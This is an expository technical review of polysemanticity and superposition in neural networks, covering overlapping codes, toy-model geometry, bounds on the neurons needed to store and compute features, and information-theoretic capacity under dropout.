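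In the experiments with four-variable clauses, overlapping codes didn't let the layer compute more features than it had neurons. Errors appeared when there were about as many clauses as neurons, because the weights ran out of space. With 32 inputs and 32 neurons, about 16 neurons have positive output weights, and each of them has about 16 positive incoming weights. A clause needs four of these on the same neuron, so each neuron has room for about four clauses. That gives the layer room for about 64 code memberships, or two neurons per clause when there are 32 clauses. The networks became inaccurate once the average fell below about 1.5 to 2 neurons per clause. The limit is much less strict for two-variable clauses, which take up less space and overlap more.

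### Are overlapping solutions simply more numerous?

Adler and colleagues suggest that training finds overlapping codes because there are far more of them than non-overlapping ones. Gradient descent, the usual training method, adjusts the weights step by step until no small change improves the loss. If most of its possible stopping points have overlapping codes, it will probably stop at one of those. They offer this as a hypothesis and would like more evidence or a proof.

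Assignments in which clauses share neurons can far outnumber those in which they don't. If each of eight clauses takes two of the 16 neurons, there are 120 possible pairs for each clause and about 4 × 10¹⁶ ways to choose pairs for all eight. Only about 8 × 10¹⁰ of these, or two in a million, avoid sharing any neuron between clauses. Some of the overlapping choices would not work, such as those that give two clauses the same pair, but most choices give every clause a different pair.

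Chan's informal experiments in *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* fit the hypothesis. Chan trained networks to compute absolute values and pairwise ANDs, tasks that a monosemantic code could solve perfectly. Small networks often got stuck at a low but nonzero loss. Much wider ones consistently reached zero loss, but their neurons were still polysemantic, so failure to find a perfect solution can't explain all the sharing.

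But gradient descent doesn't choose among solutions at random, so a count of them isn't enough to tell how often training reaches each kind. That depends on how many starting points lead to each kind, which details of training can change a great deal. Jermyn and colleagues made codes far more monosemantic just by changing the learning rate or the starting biases, neither of which made monosemantic solutions more numerous. Their task was different, so this doesn't refute the hypothesis for logical formulas, but it does show that training doesn't necessarily find the more numerous kind of solution.

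Adler and colleagues also tracked how codes formed in a network with 32 neurons and four clauses of four variables. The weights started with random signs, so a few neurons happened to have positive weights for all four inputs of a clause. The number of such neurons with positive output weights rose sharply within the first pass through the training data and stopped rising after the second. Training error was still around 55% shortly afterwards and disappeared only after the signs of the weights had rearranged in the neurons with negative output weights.

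This points to another explanation, which doesn't depend on how many solutions exist. The loss rewards correct answers, and nothing in the training setup that Adler and colleagues describe rewards the network for using few neurons. If a neuron's initial weights partly suit two clauses, strengthening both responses may help with both, as long as other neurons keep the clauses distinguishable. Codes would then overlap because training uses every neuron that helps. Training the same network from many random starts, with and without a penalty on activations, could help separate the two explanations. If the penalty made most networks monosemantic, the lack of a reward for using few neurons would be the more likely cause. Under the incidental model, we would expect some sharing to remain even with the penalty.

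### Features that belong together

So far, the features have been unrelated by design. In a trained network, somebody has to judge whether the inputs that activate a neuron have anything in common. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) traces this distinction to 2016 work on image networks by Nguyen and colleagues, who described "multifaceted" neurons that respond to many types of feature. Such a neuron is "polysemantic" only if those features are unrelated. A neuron that fires for both shop fronts and shop interiors would be multifaceted, while one that fires for shop fronts and violins would probably be polysemantic.

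*Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) offers a stricter test. A neuron that combines several input features is clearly polysemantic if those features are independent and don't interact in the process that generates the data. The test works for artificial data because the researcher writes that process. Nobody has a description of the process that generates web pages or photographs, and the features of such data are rarely independent.

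A network can benefit from combining correlated features. Suppose two features have equal variance and a correlation of 0.9. A neuron that represents their average captures 95% of their combined variance, so a second neuron would add little. Chan notes that datasets contain many correlations that people would overlook, such as traces of a particular camera or of the software that processed an image. Features that seem unrelated to a researcher may therefore be closely related in the training data. Chan doubts that this explains the more obvious cases of polysemanticity in language models, where the features are almost certainly unrelated.

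A computation can also require a combination that looks unnatural. Chan trained a network with four ReLU neurons to multiply two independent numbers, x and y. The natural way for such a network to do this relies on the identity

xy = ¼(x + y)² − ¼(x − y)²

and approximates each square with straight segments. Each neuron then responds to x + y or x − y. A researcher who varied x and y separately would find that every neuron responds to both, and might call them all polysemantic. With x + y and x − y on the list of features instead, each neuron responds to only one. The problem has two dimensions under either description, so there is no superposition.

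Sometimes the relationship between features is useful to the network. *Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes this as structural interference. Its example is the days of the week, which a model may store in a shared subspace because it needs to represent their order and repetition. If the seven days lie on a circle in a plane, they could equally count as seven overlapping features in two dimensions or as one cyclic quantity, the position in the week, that needs two dimensions. Separating the days into unrelated features would lose their order.

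Ivanov and colleagues contrast this with incidental interference, in which features such as marine biology and abstract algebra share dimensions because they almost never occur together. They cite Lecomte and colleagues for the idea but use "incidental" somewhat differently. In the model by Lecomte and colleagues, no two features ever occur together, so which pairs share a neuron depends on chance rather than on how rarely they occur together.

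As with the coloured shapes, whether a neuron counts as monosemantic depends on how finely the researcher divides concepts. A neuron that detects dogs is monosemantic if the list of concepts contains "dog", but not if it contains "poodle" and "beagle" instead. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) calls a neuron polysemantic if it is salient for more than one concept. It used the classes in several datasets as concepts and compared the 30% of GPT-2's neurons that responded most strongly to each class. For IMDB, a set of film reviews divided into positive and negative, the two groups overlapped by more than 60%.

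Two random groups of that size would share about 30% of their members, so the overlap is well above chance. But positive and negative reviews also share a lot, including actors, plots and reviewing style. A neuron that responds to film reviews in general would be salient for both classes and would count as polysemantic, though it may have only one meaning. The classes were designed to sort reviews by opinion, and there is no particular reason for a model's features to match them.

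Passages about different concepts may contain the same word, another complication that *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines in individual neurons. A neuron that fires on text about both lenders and riversides may simply be responding to the word "bank". Researchers would call it polysemantic if they label text by meaning, but monosemantic if they label it by spelling. To find out which description fits, they could test the neuron on text about lenders that doesn't contain the word.

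### How to tell the causes apart

Changing the network or its training should affect polysemanticity differently depending on its cause, at least in toy models with a fixed list of features. As a layer widens, a shortage of neurons ends once there are as many neurons as features. Incidental polysemanticity declines gradually and can persist until the number of neurons approaches the square of the number of features. Features that share a neuron because they are related may keep sharing it at any width. Overlapping codes like those Adler and colleagues found can also persist in layers with plenty of neurons.

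This test is hard to apply to language models because a wider model may also learn more features. If it does, sharing could stay constant whether or not the features have to share neurons.

Retraining from different random weights can also help show why features share neurons. Features that share neurons because they are related should do so in most runs, while chance pairings should change from run to run. But changing pairings don't rule out a shortage of neurons, since a network with too few may also have many equally good ways to group its features. Making two features that share neurons appear together more often in the data could help tell these cases apart. Training then puts more pressure on a network with spare neurons to separate them, whereas a network without spare neurons has to drop a feature, accept the errors or make other features share neurons instead.

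*Incidental polysemanticity* proposes, but doesn't test, a more direct intervention on a single neuron as a possible way to remove incidental polysemanticity. The researcher duplicates a neuron that represents two features, halves the outgoing weights of both copies so that the next layer receives the same total input, adds a little noise to their incoming weights, and resumes training. If the sharing was incidental, the copies may diverge until each represents one feature. This is a flawed diagnostic because duplication adds a neuron, which a network with too few neurons could also use to separate the two features. Replacing an idle neuron with the copy, if the layer has one, would avoid this problem by keeping the number of neurons the same.

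Most of these tests need a list of the network's features, which is available for toy models but not for language models. The report leaves open whether researchers can distinguish incidental from necessary polysemanticity using only the final weights, or also need a record of training. Chan suspects that superposition causes a substantial fraction of the polysemanticity in real models, and considers imperfect training one of the most likely other causes. But Chan has no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has yet measured how much a shortage of neurons, rotation and redundancy against noise each contribute to polysemanticity in a trained model.

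## Superposition codes, with more features than neurons

Because some directions in a superposition code have to overlap, the extra features are useful only if a decoder can remove enough of the interference. The definition by Prieto and colleagues, which Shi and colleagues adopt in their survey, states both points formally. A set of features is in superposition if it meets two conditions:

- **Overlap:** for every feature i in the set, there is another feature j in the set with wᵢ · wⱼ ≠ 0.
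- **Recovery:** a single decoder reaches R² ≥ 1 − ε on every feature in the set, where ε is a chosen tolerance.

The rotated code fails the overlap condition because its directions are orthogonal, even though its neurons look polysemantic. Since R² is an average over inputs, a decoder can fail completely on some inputs and still meet the recovery condition if those inputs are rare. Whether a code meets this condition therefore depends on the tolerance, on how often features occur together and on which decoders we allow. Prieto and colleagues call superposition linear if a linear decoder can recover the feature, and non-linear if only a non-linear decoder can.

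### Two features in one dimension

In the earlier example of one neuron with two sparse features, suppose the features f₁ and f₂ are independent, and each is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. If the neuron stores h = f₁ − f₂, its activation is 1 when only the first feature is present, −1 when only the second is present, and 0 when both or neither are present.

A ReLU decoder estimates f₁ as ReLU(h) and f₂ as ReLU(−h). It makes a mistake only when both features are present, because it then reports that both are absent. This happens with probability p², so the mean squared error for each feature is p². The variance of each feature is p(1 − p), which gives

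R² = 1 − p² / (p(1 − p)) = 1 − p / (1 − p)

R² is 0 at p = 0.5, 0.89 at p = 0.1 and 0.99 at p = 0.01, and it approaches 1 as the features become rarer.

The best linear decoder for f₁ is p + h/2. It returns p + 0.5 instead of 1 when only the first feature is present, and p − 0.5 instead of 0 when only the second is present. These errors occur whenever either feature appears alone, so they don't become rarer relative to the features as p falls. Each feature contributes half of the variance of h, so the best linear decoder explains half the variance of either feature (R² = 1/2) for every p.

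The neuron could instead store only f₁, with the decoder always outputting 0 for f₂, for a total error of p. Sharing the neuron has a total error of 2p², which is lower whenever p is below 1/2. If the decoder can output the average value of f₂ instead of 0, the error from dropping f₂ is only p(1 − p), and sharing with the ReLU decoder is better when p is below 1/3.

### Three features in two dimensions

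Three features can have directions 120 degrees apart: w₁ = (1, 0), w₂ = (−0.5, 0.87) and w₃ = (−0.5, −0.87). Every pair has an inner product of −0.5. The decoder applies a ReLU to the inner product of h with each direction.

If only the first feature is present, at strength t, the readings are t, −t/2 and −t/2. The ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, so recovery is exact at any strength. If all three features are present at equal strength, their directions cancel and h is (0, 0), the same as for an empty input, so no decoder can tell these two inputs apart.

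With two features present at strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The ReLU decoder identifies the right features but halves their strengths. The activations still contain the missing information. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the features are red, green and blue. A dark red with strengths (1/3, 0, 0) produces the same activations as a salmon with strengths (1, 2/3, 2/3), because adding an equal amount of all three colours doesn't change the activations. But if at most two colours are present, at least one strength must be zero, and only one combination of non-negative strengths fits the activations. A decoder can find it by multiplying the readings by 2/3 and subtracting the smallest result from all three. For the two features at strength 1, this turns 0.33, 0.33 and −0.67 into 1, 1 and 0.

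### The least possible interference

The number of features and the number of dimensions set a minimum on the total overlap. If the columns of W are d unit vectors in m dimensions, with d > m, the matrix G = WᵀW contains all their inner products.

1. Each direction has an inner product of 1 with itself, so the diagonal entries of G add up to d. The eigenvalues of G therefore also add up to d.
2. At most m of the eigenvalues are nonzero, because the directions lie in m dimensions.
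3. The squared entries of G add up to the same total as its squared eigenvalues. That total is smallest when m eigenvalues all equal d/m, which gives m × (d/m)² = d²/m.
4. The diagonal contributes d to this total, and the rest comes from overlaps between different features.

The sum of (wᵢ · wⱼ)² over all i ≠ j is therefore at least

d²/m − d = d(d − m)/m

For five directions in a plane, the bound is 5 × 3/2 = 7.5. In a regular pentagon, each direction has two neighbours at 72 degrees, with an inner product of 0.31, and two others at 144 degrees, with an inner product of −0.81. The squares of these four inner products sum to 1.5, so the total for all five directions is 7.5, and the pentagon has the least interference possible. Mathematicians call an arrangement of unit vectors that reaches the bound a tight frame.

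Dividing the bound by the number of pairs gives an average squared overlap close to 1/m when features far outnumber dimensions. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, a typical overlap can be as small as 0.03. One feature then barely interferes with another, but these small effects can add up when many features are present.

The error depends on the decoder. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, decoding the pentagon along the features' own directions gives a total squared error of 7.5, while the best linear decoder reduces it to d − m = 3. With a ReLU, the sign of each overlap also matters. All the overlaps in the triangle are negative, so the ReLU removes all interference from a single feature. The pentagon also has positive overlaps of 0.31, which pass through the ReLU unless a negative bias first pushes them below zero.

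### Feature capacity

The bound describes all the features together. To describe how much room a single feature has, Scherlis and colleagues, in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define its capacity as

Cᵢ = ‖wᵢ‖⁴ / Σⱼ (wᵢ · wⱼ)²

where the sum includes the feature itself. Elhage and colleagues call the same quantity the feature's dimensionality. A feature whose direction is orthogonal to all others has a capacity of 1. Each feature in an opposite pair has 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2, and each feature in the pentagon has 1/(1 + 1.5) = 2/5.

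The capacities add up to at most m. To see why, let F = WWᵀ and suppose the directions span all m dimensions. The denominator of Cᵢ equals wᵢᵀFwᵢ, so the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives Cᵢ ≤ wᵢᵀF⁻¹wᵢ. These bounds add up to the trace of F⁻¹F, which is m. The total reaches m only if every direction is an eigenvector of F.

Ivanov and colleagues use this condition to explain why features in toy models form separate groups. Eigenvectors of F with different eigenvalues are orthogonal, so features with different eigenvalues don't interfere. Features that share an eigenvalue form a tight frame in their own subspace. Their example has five features in three dimensions. Rock, paper and scissors form a triangle in a plane, while heads and tails point in opposite directions along the remaining axis. The capacities sum to 3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1/2 = 3, so the features use all the capacity of the three dimensions.

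### What training finds in the toy model

These results show which codes are possible. To find out which ones training produces, Elhage and colleagues used the same reconstruction task as in their experiment with ten features and five neurons, but without a ReLU on the hidden layer:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

The hidden axes are therefore arbitrary, and the model tests how features share dimensions without testing whether they line up with neurons. Training minimises the weighted squared error

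loss = Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′)²

averaged over inputs, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i.

When features are rare, most inputs that aren't empty contain a single feature. If that feature has strength 1, then adding up the loss over the possible choices of feature gives

Σᵢ Iᵢ (1 − ReLU(‖wᵢ‖² + bᵢ))² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ ReLU(wᵢ · wⱼ + bⱼ)²

The left-hand sum falls as the network represents more features, and the right-hand sum is the loss from interference. In a network without the ReLU, every overlap adds to the loss, and representing more than m features never reduces the total. With the ReLU, negative overlaps add nothing. A negative bias can also remove small positive overlaps, but it weakens the feature being read.

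In one experiment, a network had to fit five features of decreasing importance into two dimensions. When every feature was always present, it represented the two most important ones in orthogonal directions and did not represent the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored the four most important as two opposite pairs. At 90%, it stored all five as a pentagon. Larger networks behaved similarly, and the less important features were again the first to share dimensions.

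The best code changes abruptly between these arrangements. Elhage and colleagues mapped the changes for two features in one dimension, varying the features' sparsity and relative importance. The example with h = f₁ − f₂ roughly illustrates their result. If errors on f₂ count I times as much as errors on f₁, the loss is Ip for dropping f₂, p for dropping f₁, and (1 + I)p² for sharing. With equal importance, sharing has the lowest loss when p is below 0.5. If either feature is ten times as important as the other, p has to be below about 0.09. The best code jumps from one arrangement to another at the threshold because two loss curves cross there.

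Elhage and colleagues then gave 400 features equal importance and trained the network to store them in 30 dimensions. As the features became rarer, their capacities clustered at a few fractions, which correspond to regular shapes:

| Shape | Features | Dimensions | Capacity of each feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
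| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes also solve the Thomson problem of how electrons that repel one another would settle on a sphere. This is because, if the represented features all have length 1 and the biases are zero, the only part of the single-feature loss that can still change is a penalty on directions that lie too close together.

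Elhage and colleagues thought there was a good chance that such neat shapes were partly peculiar to their model. Unequal features distort them. In a pentagon of features that were each present 5% of the time, making one feature rarer drew its neighbours towards it. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best arrangement became two opposite pairs, with the rare feature left out. Training also often ended with a worse arrangement than the best one, because moving from one shape to another was difficult.

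The model of Scherlis and colleagues uses a quadratic objective instead of the ReLU loss and tends to form one large group of overlapping features rather than small shapes. It also gives an exact condition for when features should share dimensions. For independent features with an average of zero, this depends on kurtosis, which is the average fourth power of a feature divided by the square of its average square. Shi and colleagues explain that if the kurtosis is above 3, the value for a bell curve, features of intermediate importance should get a fraction of a dimension, while more important features get a whole dimension and less important ones get none. If it is below 3, every feature should get either a whole dimension or none. For example, a feature that is absent with probability 1 − p and otherwise equally likely to be 1 or −1 has a kurtosis of 1/p, so sharing can be optimal if the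 feature is present less than a third of the time. The condition describes the best allocation, which training may not reach.

### When overlap helps

Features in real data are often correlated. Elhage and colleagues tested the effect of correlation by making certain features always appear together, with independently varying strengths. Training tended to make the directions of these features orthogonal. When there was no room for that, it placed them side by side, and with even less room it merged them into a single direction for their combined strength. Features that never appeared together tended to get opposite directions, which let the ReLU remove the interference.

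Prieto and colleagues show that overlap can also improve recovery. In the simplest case, two features always have the same value f. If both have the direction 0.71 in a one-dimensional layer, then h = 1.41f, and a reading along either direction gives 0.71 × 1.41f = f. Half of this comes from the feature itself and half is interference from its partner. No nonlinearity is needed, because the two values are always equal and the interference is therefore always the right size.

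To study realistic correlations, Prieto and colleagues trained the toy model on Wikipedia passages, with each feature marking whether one of 10,000 common words was present. The directions for "December" and "Christmas" overlapped, so "December" helped the network reconstruct "Christmas". When a passage mentioned every month, the months' contributions nearly cancelled, so the network didn't falsely reconstruct "Christmas". The directions for the twelve months lay roughly on a circle, matching how often the months appeared together in the text.

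Whether a network uses correlations in this way depends partly on how many dimensions it has. In a smaller experiment, Prieto and colleagues trained networks on 12 features with circular correlations. Networks with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle. Those with six to ten dimensions arranged them in opposite pairs and relied on the ReLU to filter out interference. With 12 dimensions, every feature had its own orthogonal direction. Weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, also encourages the use of correlations. Filtering out interference requires directions of length about 1, so the squared weights add up to about d, the number of features, while a code that relies on correlations can work with a total of m, the number of dimensions.

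In a layer with 800 dimensions, Prieto and colleagues found 522 words in linear superposition and 4,073 in non-linear superposition, using a lenient recovery threshold of 0.5. That is nearly six recoverable features per dimension. But this count overstates how many words the layer stores independently, because the decoder partly inferred words from others that usually appear with them. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members had an R² above 0.5 in real passages but close to zero when each word appeared alone. In 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles", other words improved its reconstruction. This inference may also fail on unusual combinations like "Christmas in July", an example from *High-probability guarantees for linear accessibility in feature superposition* (Vompa, 2026).

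### How many neurons recovery takes

Suppose up to k of the d features can be present at once, with values between −1 and 1, and a decoder has to recover every value to within ε. The number of neurons needed depends on the decoder and on whether it must work for every combination of features or only most.

*How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) studies a single linear decoder that must work for every combination of k features. This works if no two feature directions overlap by more than ε/k, because the interference from k features then adds up to at most ε. Random directions in a layer of m neurons typically overlap by about 1/√m, so m has to grow as k²/ε². Keeping every pair of the d features within the limit adds a factor of log d. For a million features with ten present at once and ε = 0.5, the formula in the proof gives about 24,000 neurons, allowing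 a 10% chance that some pair of random directions exceeds the limit. With 20 present, it gives about 96,000.

Garg and colleagues also proved that no other choice of directions can do much better, even if the decoder reads each feature along a different direction from the one that stores it. They argue by contradiction. If the layer is too narrow, every sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. By a result from graph theory, some feature then has at least 2k others that each interfere with its reading by more than ε/k. At least k of these shift the reading the same way, so an input that contains those k features produces an error above ε. The number of neurons must therefore grow at least as fast as (k²/log k) × log(d/k).

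Adding a bias and a ReLU to the decoder doesn't lower this requirement when features are either on or off. The ReLU output is positive exactly when the linear reading exceeds a threshold, so a ReLU decoder can detect a feature only if a linear reading separates inputs with the feature from inputs without it. This is consistent with the one-neuron example, in which the ReLU decoder was accurate on average but always failed when both features were present.

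The layer can be much narrower if occasional failures are acceptable. Interference from k features with random directions is partly positive and partly negative, so it typically grows as √k instead of k. Vompa proved that for any given set of k active features, random directions work with probability 1 − δ when m is about (2k/ε²) × ln(2d/δ). With a million features, ten present at once, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.1, this gives about 1,350 neurons instead of 24,000. The same directions may fail for another set of ten features.

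Ivanitskiy and colleagues found a similar gap for the ReLU decoder in identifying which on-off features are present. With suitable directions, it correctly identifies almost all random combinations of up to about m/log d features, but every combination only up to about √m. In one of their examples, 50 features share 25 dimensions, and every pair of directions overlaps by 1/7 or −1/7. With k features present, the reading can be as high as k/7 for an absent feature and as low as 1 − (k − 1)/7 for a present one. A threshold is guaranteed to separate the two only if k is at most 3. However, they also show an input with six features that the decoder identifies correctly, because much of the interference cancels.

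Sparse optimisation can recover every combination exactly with far fewer neurons than a linear decoder needs. One method, basis pursuit, chooses the set of feature values with the smallest sum of absolute values from all those that could have produced the activations. It needs only about k log(d/k) neurons if the feature directions roughly preserve the length of every sparse combination of features, as random directions usually do. The triangle doesn't meet this condition when all three features can be present, because its directions add up to zero.

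| Decoder | Inputs it has to handle | Neurons needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | Every combination of k features | Between (k²/log k) log(d/k) and k² log d |
| Linear with bias and ReLU, for on-off features | Every combination of k features | At least (k²/log k) log(d/k) |
| Linear, with random directions | A given combination, with high probability | k log d |
| Sparse optimisation | Every combination of k features | k log(d/k) |

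Sparse optimisation usually takes many steps, while one layer of a network applies a single weighted sum and nonlinearity. Vompa notes that transformers can in principle do this decoding step by step over several layers. A language model could therefore store features too densely for any one-step decoder to read, but this doesn't show that trained models do so.

A similar limit applies to training in the toy model. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained it with 10,000 equally important features, of which 50 were present on average. Narrow layers represented some features and ignored the others, even though nothing in the data distinguished the two groups. Wider layers represented a larger share, until every feature had a direction. The width at which this happened grew as k log(d/k), where k is now the average number of features present. Here that expression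 is about 265, and the width is this value times a constant of order one. Below that width, the loss fell only slowly as neurons were added, and well above it, the loss was inversely proportional to the number of neurons. When some features were more common than others, the network represented the common ones first and needed a wider layer to represent them all.

### Why computing takes more neurons than storing

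A layer also has to compute new features from the ones it receives. Suppose a network receives on-off features and must produce d′ outputs, each the AND of two inputs. If only a fixed number of these outputs can be on at once, the number of neurons needed to store them grows as log d′. Adler and Shavit (2024) established the first lower bounds on the resources needed to compute them in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*.

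The lower bound on the number of neurons comes from counting the bits needed to specify the network's behaviour. A general-purpose architecture should be able to produce the same d′ ANDs in any order, depending on how its weights are set. There are d′! orders, and each requires different weights, so the weights must hold at least log₂(d′!) bits, or roughly d′ log d′. A layer that connects m neurons to m others has m² weights. If the number of layers and the precision of each weight are fixed, m must therefore grow at least as √(d′ log d′).

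For a million ANDs, the weights must hold about 18.5 million bits. This would require a single square matrix of 8-bit weights to have at least 1,520 neurons on each side, and a billion ANDs would require about 60,000. By comparison, the random directions used by Garg and colleagues can store a million features in about 960 neurons and a billion in about 1,400, if at most two features are present at once.

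Adler and Shavit also constructed networks that come close to the lower bound when at most two inputs are on, with a width that grows as √d′ × log d′. But the bound applies to an architecture that must be able to produce every ordering, so a network built for one function may need fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a construction by Hänni and colleagues that computes all pairwise ANDs of d inputs at once. Each neuron receives a random subset of the inputs and has a bias of −1, so it fires when at least two of them are on. A decoder checks whether a particular pair is on by averaging the neurons that receive both inputs. If each input arrives on its own neuron, the required width grows only as (log d)⁸, though for a million inputs that expression is already about 25 billion.

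Training doesn't necessarily produce such codes. Braun and colleagues trained a network with 50 neurons to apply a ReLU to each of 100 sparse features, and it achieved a lower loss than a network that handled 50 features perfectly and ignored the rest. Bhagat and colleagues showed that this advantage, which had looked like computation in superposition, depended on the setup also mixing the features together linearly.

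Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim then trained a network on the task without the mixing. With the usual squared error, it handled only half the features. When they raised the errors to the fourth power, which penalizes a few large errors much more than many small ones, the network spread its errors over all 100 features. Each feature used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 features. Moving one feature's activation pattern onto another feature's neurons made the network output the other feature in every pair they tested, which is strong evidence that the network was using the shared code. The outputs were too weak, with an average slope of about 0.81 instead of 1.

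## How much information each code carries, and what noise does to it

So far, the number of neurons a superposition code needs has depended on the decoder. Information theory gives a minimum that holds for every decoder, because it compares how many bits the features contain with how many the neurons can carry.

### Entropy and channel capacity

The entropy of a random quantity is the average number of bits it takes to specify its value. If the possible values have probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on, the entropy is

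H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

Four equally likely messages have an entropy of 2 bits, since two yes-or-no answers single out one of them. If a feature is present in 10% of inputs, its presence or absence has less than 1 bit of entropy, because guessing "absent" is right 90% of the time. The entropy is −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1, or about 0.47 bits.

A channel is anything that carries a signal from a sender to a receiver, such as a neuron. The mutual information between the two ends is the entropy of the input minus the entropy that remains in the input once the output is known. The channel's capacity is the highest mutual information that any input probabilities can achieve. A noiseless neuron with two possible values has a capacity of 1 bit, and one with 65,536 possible values has a capacity of 16 bits. The two-valued neuron's capacity drops to 0.8 bits if it fails a fifth of the time and the receiver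 can detect each failure.

### The smallest number of neurons per feature

Marshall and Kirchner calculate how few neurons an ideal code would need for n independent features, each absent with probability S. For each feature, the code has to specify two things:

- **Whether the feature is present.** This takes h(S) = −S log₂ S − (1 − S) log₂(1 − S) bits on average.
- **Its value, if it is present.** This takes H bits, but only on a fraction 1 − S of inputs.

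All n features together therefore contain n × [h(S) + (1 − S)H] bits. If each neuron has the same precision as a feature value, m neurons can carry mH bits. Setting the two amounts equal and dividing by nH gives the optimal number of neurons per feature:

R = m/n = (1 − S) + h(S)/H

For S = 0.9 and H = 16 bits, R is 0.1 + 0.47/16, or about 0.13. An ideal code could fit 100 features into 13 neurons, while a monosemantic code would need 100.

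For large H, Marshall and Kirchner simplify the formula to R ≈ 1 − S, which allows only enough neurons to encode the values of the features that are present. The approximation becomes less accurate as features become rarer, because a larger share of the information then lies in which features are present. At S = 0.999 and H = 16, the full formula gives about 1.7 times as many neurons as the simplified one.

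The formula assumes that neurons and inputs have equal precision. If the neurons in the example carried only 8 bits each, the layer would need 26 of them. The formula also assumes no noise and an ideal decoder. For a million features with ten present on average, it gives 22 neurons at 16 bits each, whereas the random directions in Vompa's proof needed about 1,350 neurons for a linear decoder, even with errors of up to 0.5 allowed on each feature. An ideal code can use the 16 bits of a single neuron to specify one of 65,536 features, but no weighted sum can recover the feature from that neuron's value.

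Even an ideal decoder can't recover every input exactly, because the formula gives the average number of bits an input needs. Thirteen neurons hold 208 bits, enough for ten features out of 100 and their values. About 42% of inputs contain more than ten features, and there are too many such inputs for each to have its own activation pattern. This problem shrinks in larger layers, where the number of features present varies less relative to its average.

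### The comparison with trained toy models

To see how close training comes to the optimum, Marshall and Kirchner compared R with data from the 400-feature toy model of Elhage and colleagues. The model's squared weights add up to roughly the number of features it represents, so dividing its 30 dimensions by this sum gives the dimensions per feature.

Marshall and Kirchner report that R fits these data well but give no numerical measure of the fit. The data depart from R mainly at two plateaus, at 1 and 1/2 dimensions per feature, which Elhage and colleagues call "sticky". The plateau at 1/2, where features form opposite pairs, covers a wide range of sparsity. Marshall and Kirchner describe the codes on the plateaus as highly robust but suboptimal.

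The fit is limited evidence of optimal coding because R is the number of neurons needed to store every value exactly, while the toy model tolerates errors and may ignore some features. The two measures must also differ for rare features if the network uses the regular shapes that Elhage and colleagues list. At S = 0.9, R allows nearly eight features per dimension, but the densest of those shapes, the square antiprism, has fewer than three.

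### What dropout does to capacity

When dropout zeroes a random fraction D of the activations in a code without redundancy, the layer loses the same fraction of its information, because no other neuron carries what the dropped ones did. If the next layer passes on only what is left, its own dropout removes the same fraction again. A network with N such layers, each with a capacity of C bits without noise, delivers

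C(1 − D)ᴺ

With an error-correcting code, each layer sends less than it could without noise, but the next layer can recover what the missing neurons carried and pass on the whole message. The losses then don't accumulate, and the network delivers about C(1 − D) however many layers it has. For D = 0.2, the code without redundancy keeps 0.33 of the original capacity after N = 5 layers and 0.01 after 20, while the error-correcting code keeps 0.8 in both cases.

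Marshall and Kirchner prove the C(1 − D) result for a single layer by comparing each neuron with an erasure channel. This channel delivers a symbol intact with probability 1 − D and otherwise delivers an error mark. The receiver learns either everything or nothing, so a channel that would carry c bits without errors has a capacity of (1 − D)c. The proof then bounds the capacity of a neuron with dropout from both sides:

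- **Upper bound:** Anyone with an erasure channel can imitate dropout by replacing every error mark with 0. If a neuron with dropout could carry more than (1 − D)c bits, the erasure channel could too, which is impossible.
- **Lower bound:** Suppose the sender uses every activation value except 0. A 0 at the receiving end then always means that dropout has struck, so it works as an error mark. The sender has 2ᶜ − 1 values left, and the capacity is at least (1 − D) log₂(2ᶜ − 1).

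Excluding the value 0 reduces the information a 16-bit neuron can carry by only about 0.00002 bits, so the two bounds almost coincide. An on-off neuron has only one value other than 0, so its lower bound is zero. Its actual capacity at D = 0.2 is 0.62 bits, compared with 0.8 bits for a neuron that uses −1 and 1.

The result extends to many layers only if every layer decodes the damaged message and encodes it again. Codes that come close to capacity are usually long, and a single layer may be too simple to decode them. Shi and colleagues list capacity across several layers as an open question, so C(1 − D) is best treated as an upper limit for deep networks.

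### Four messages in three codes

To see how redundancy protects a message, suppose a layer has to pass on one of four equally likely messages, and the next layer doesn't know which neurons dropout has removed.

| Message | One neuron each | Two neurons | Five neurons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 0 0 0 | − − | − − − − − |
| 2 | 0 1 0 0 | + − | + + + − − |
| 3 | 0 0 1 0 | − + | − − + + + |
| 4 | 0 0 0 1 | + + | + + − + + |

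Here + and − stand for activations of 1 and −1. If we treat each message as a feature, the four-neuron code is monosemantic and the two-neuron code is a superposition code. The five-neuron code is polysemantic, since every neuron is positive for two messages, but it isn't a superposition code because it has more neurons than messages.

In the monosemantic code, losing an inactive neuron changes nothing, but losing the active one leaves 0 0 0 0, which could have come from any of the four messages. Three messages can therefore still be read after the loss of any one neuron, and two after the loss of any two.

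In the two-neuron code, losing the first neuron turns messages 1 and 2 into 0 −, and messages 3 and 4 into 0 +. The next layer can then only narrow the message down to two possibilities. If both neurons fail, no information about the message remains.

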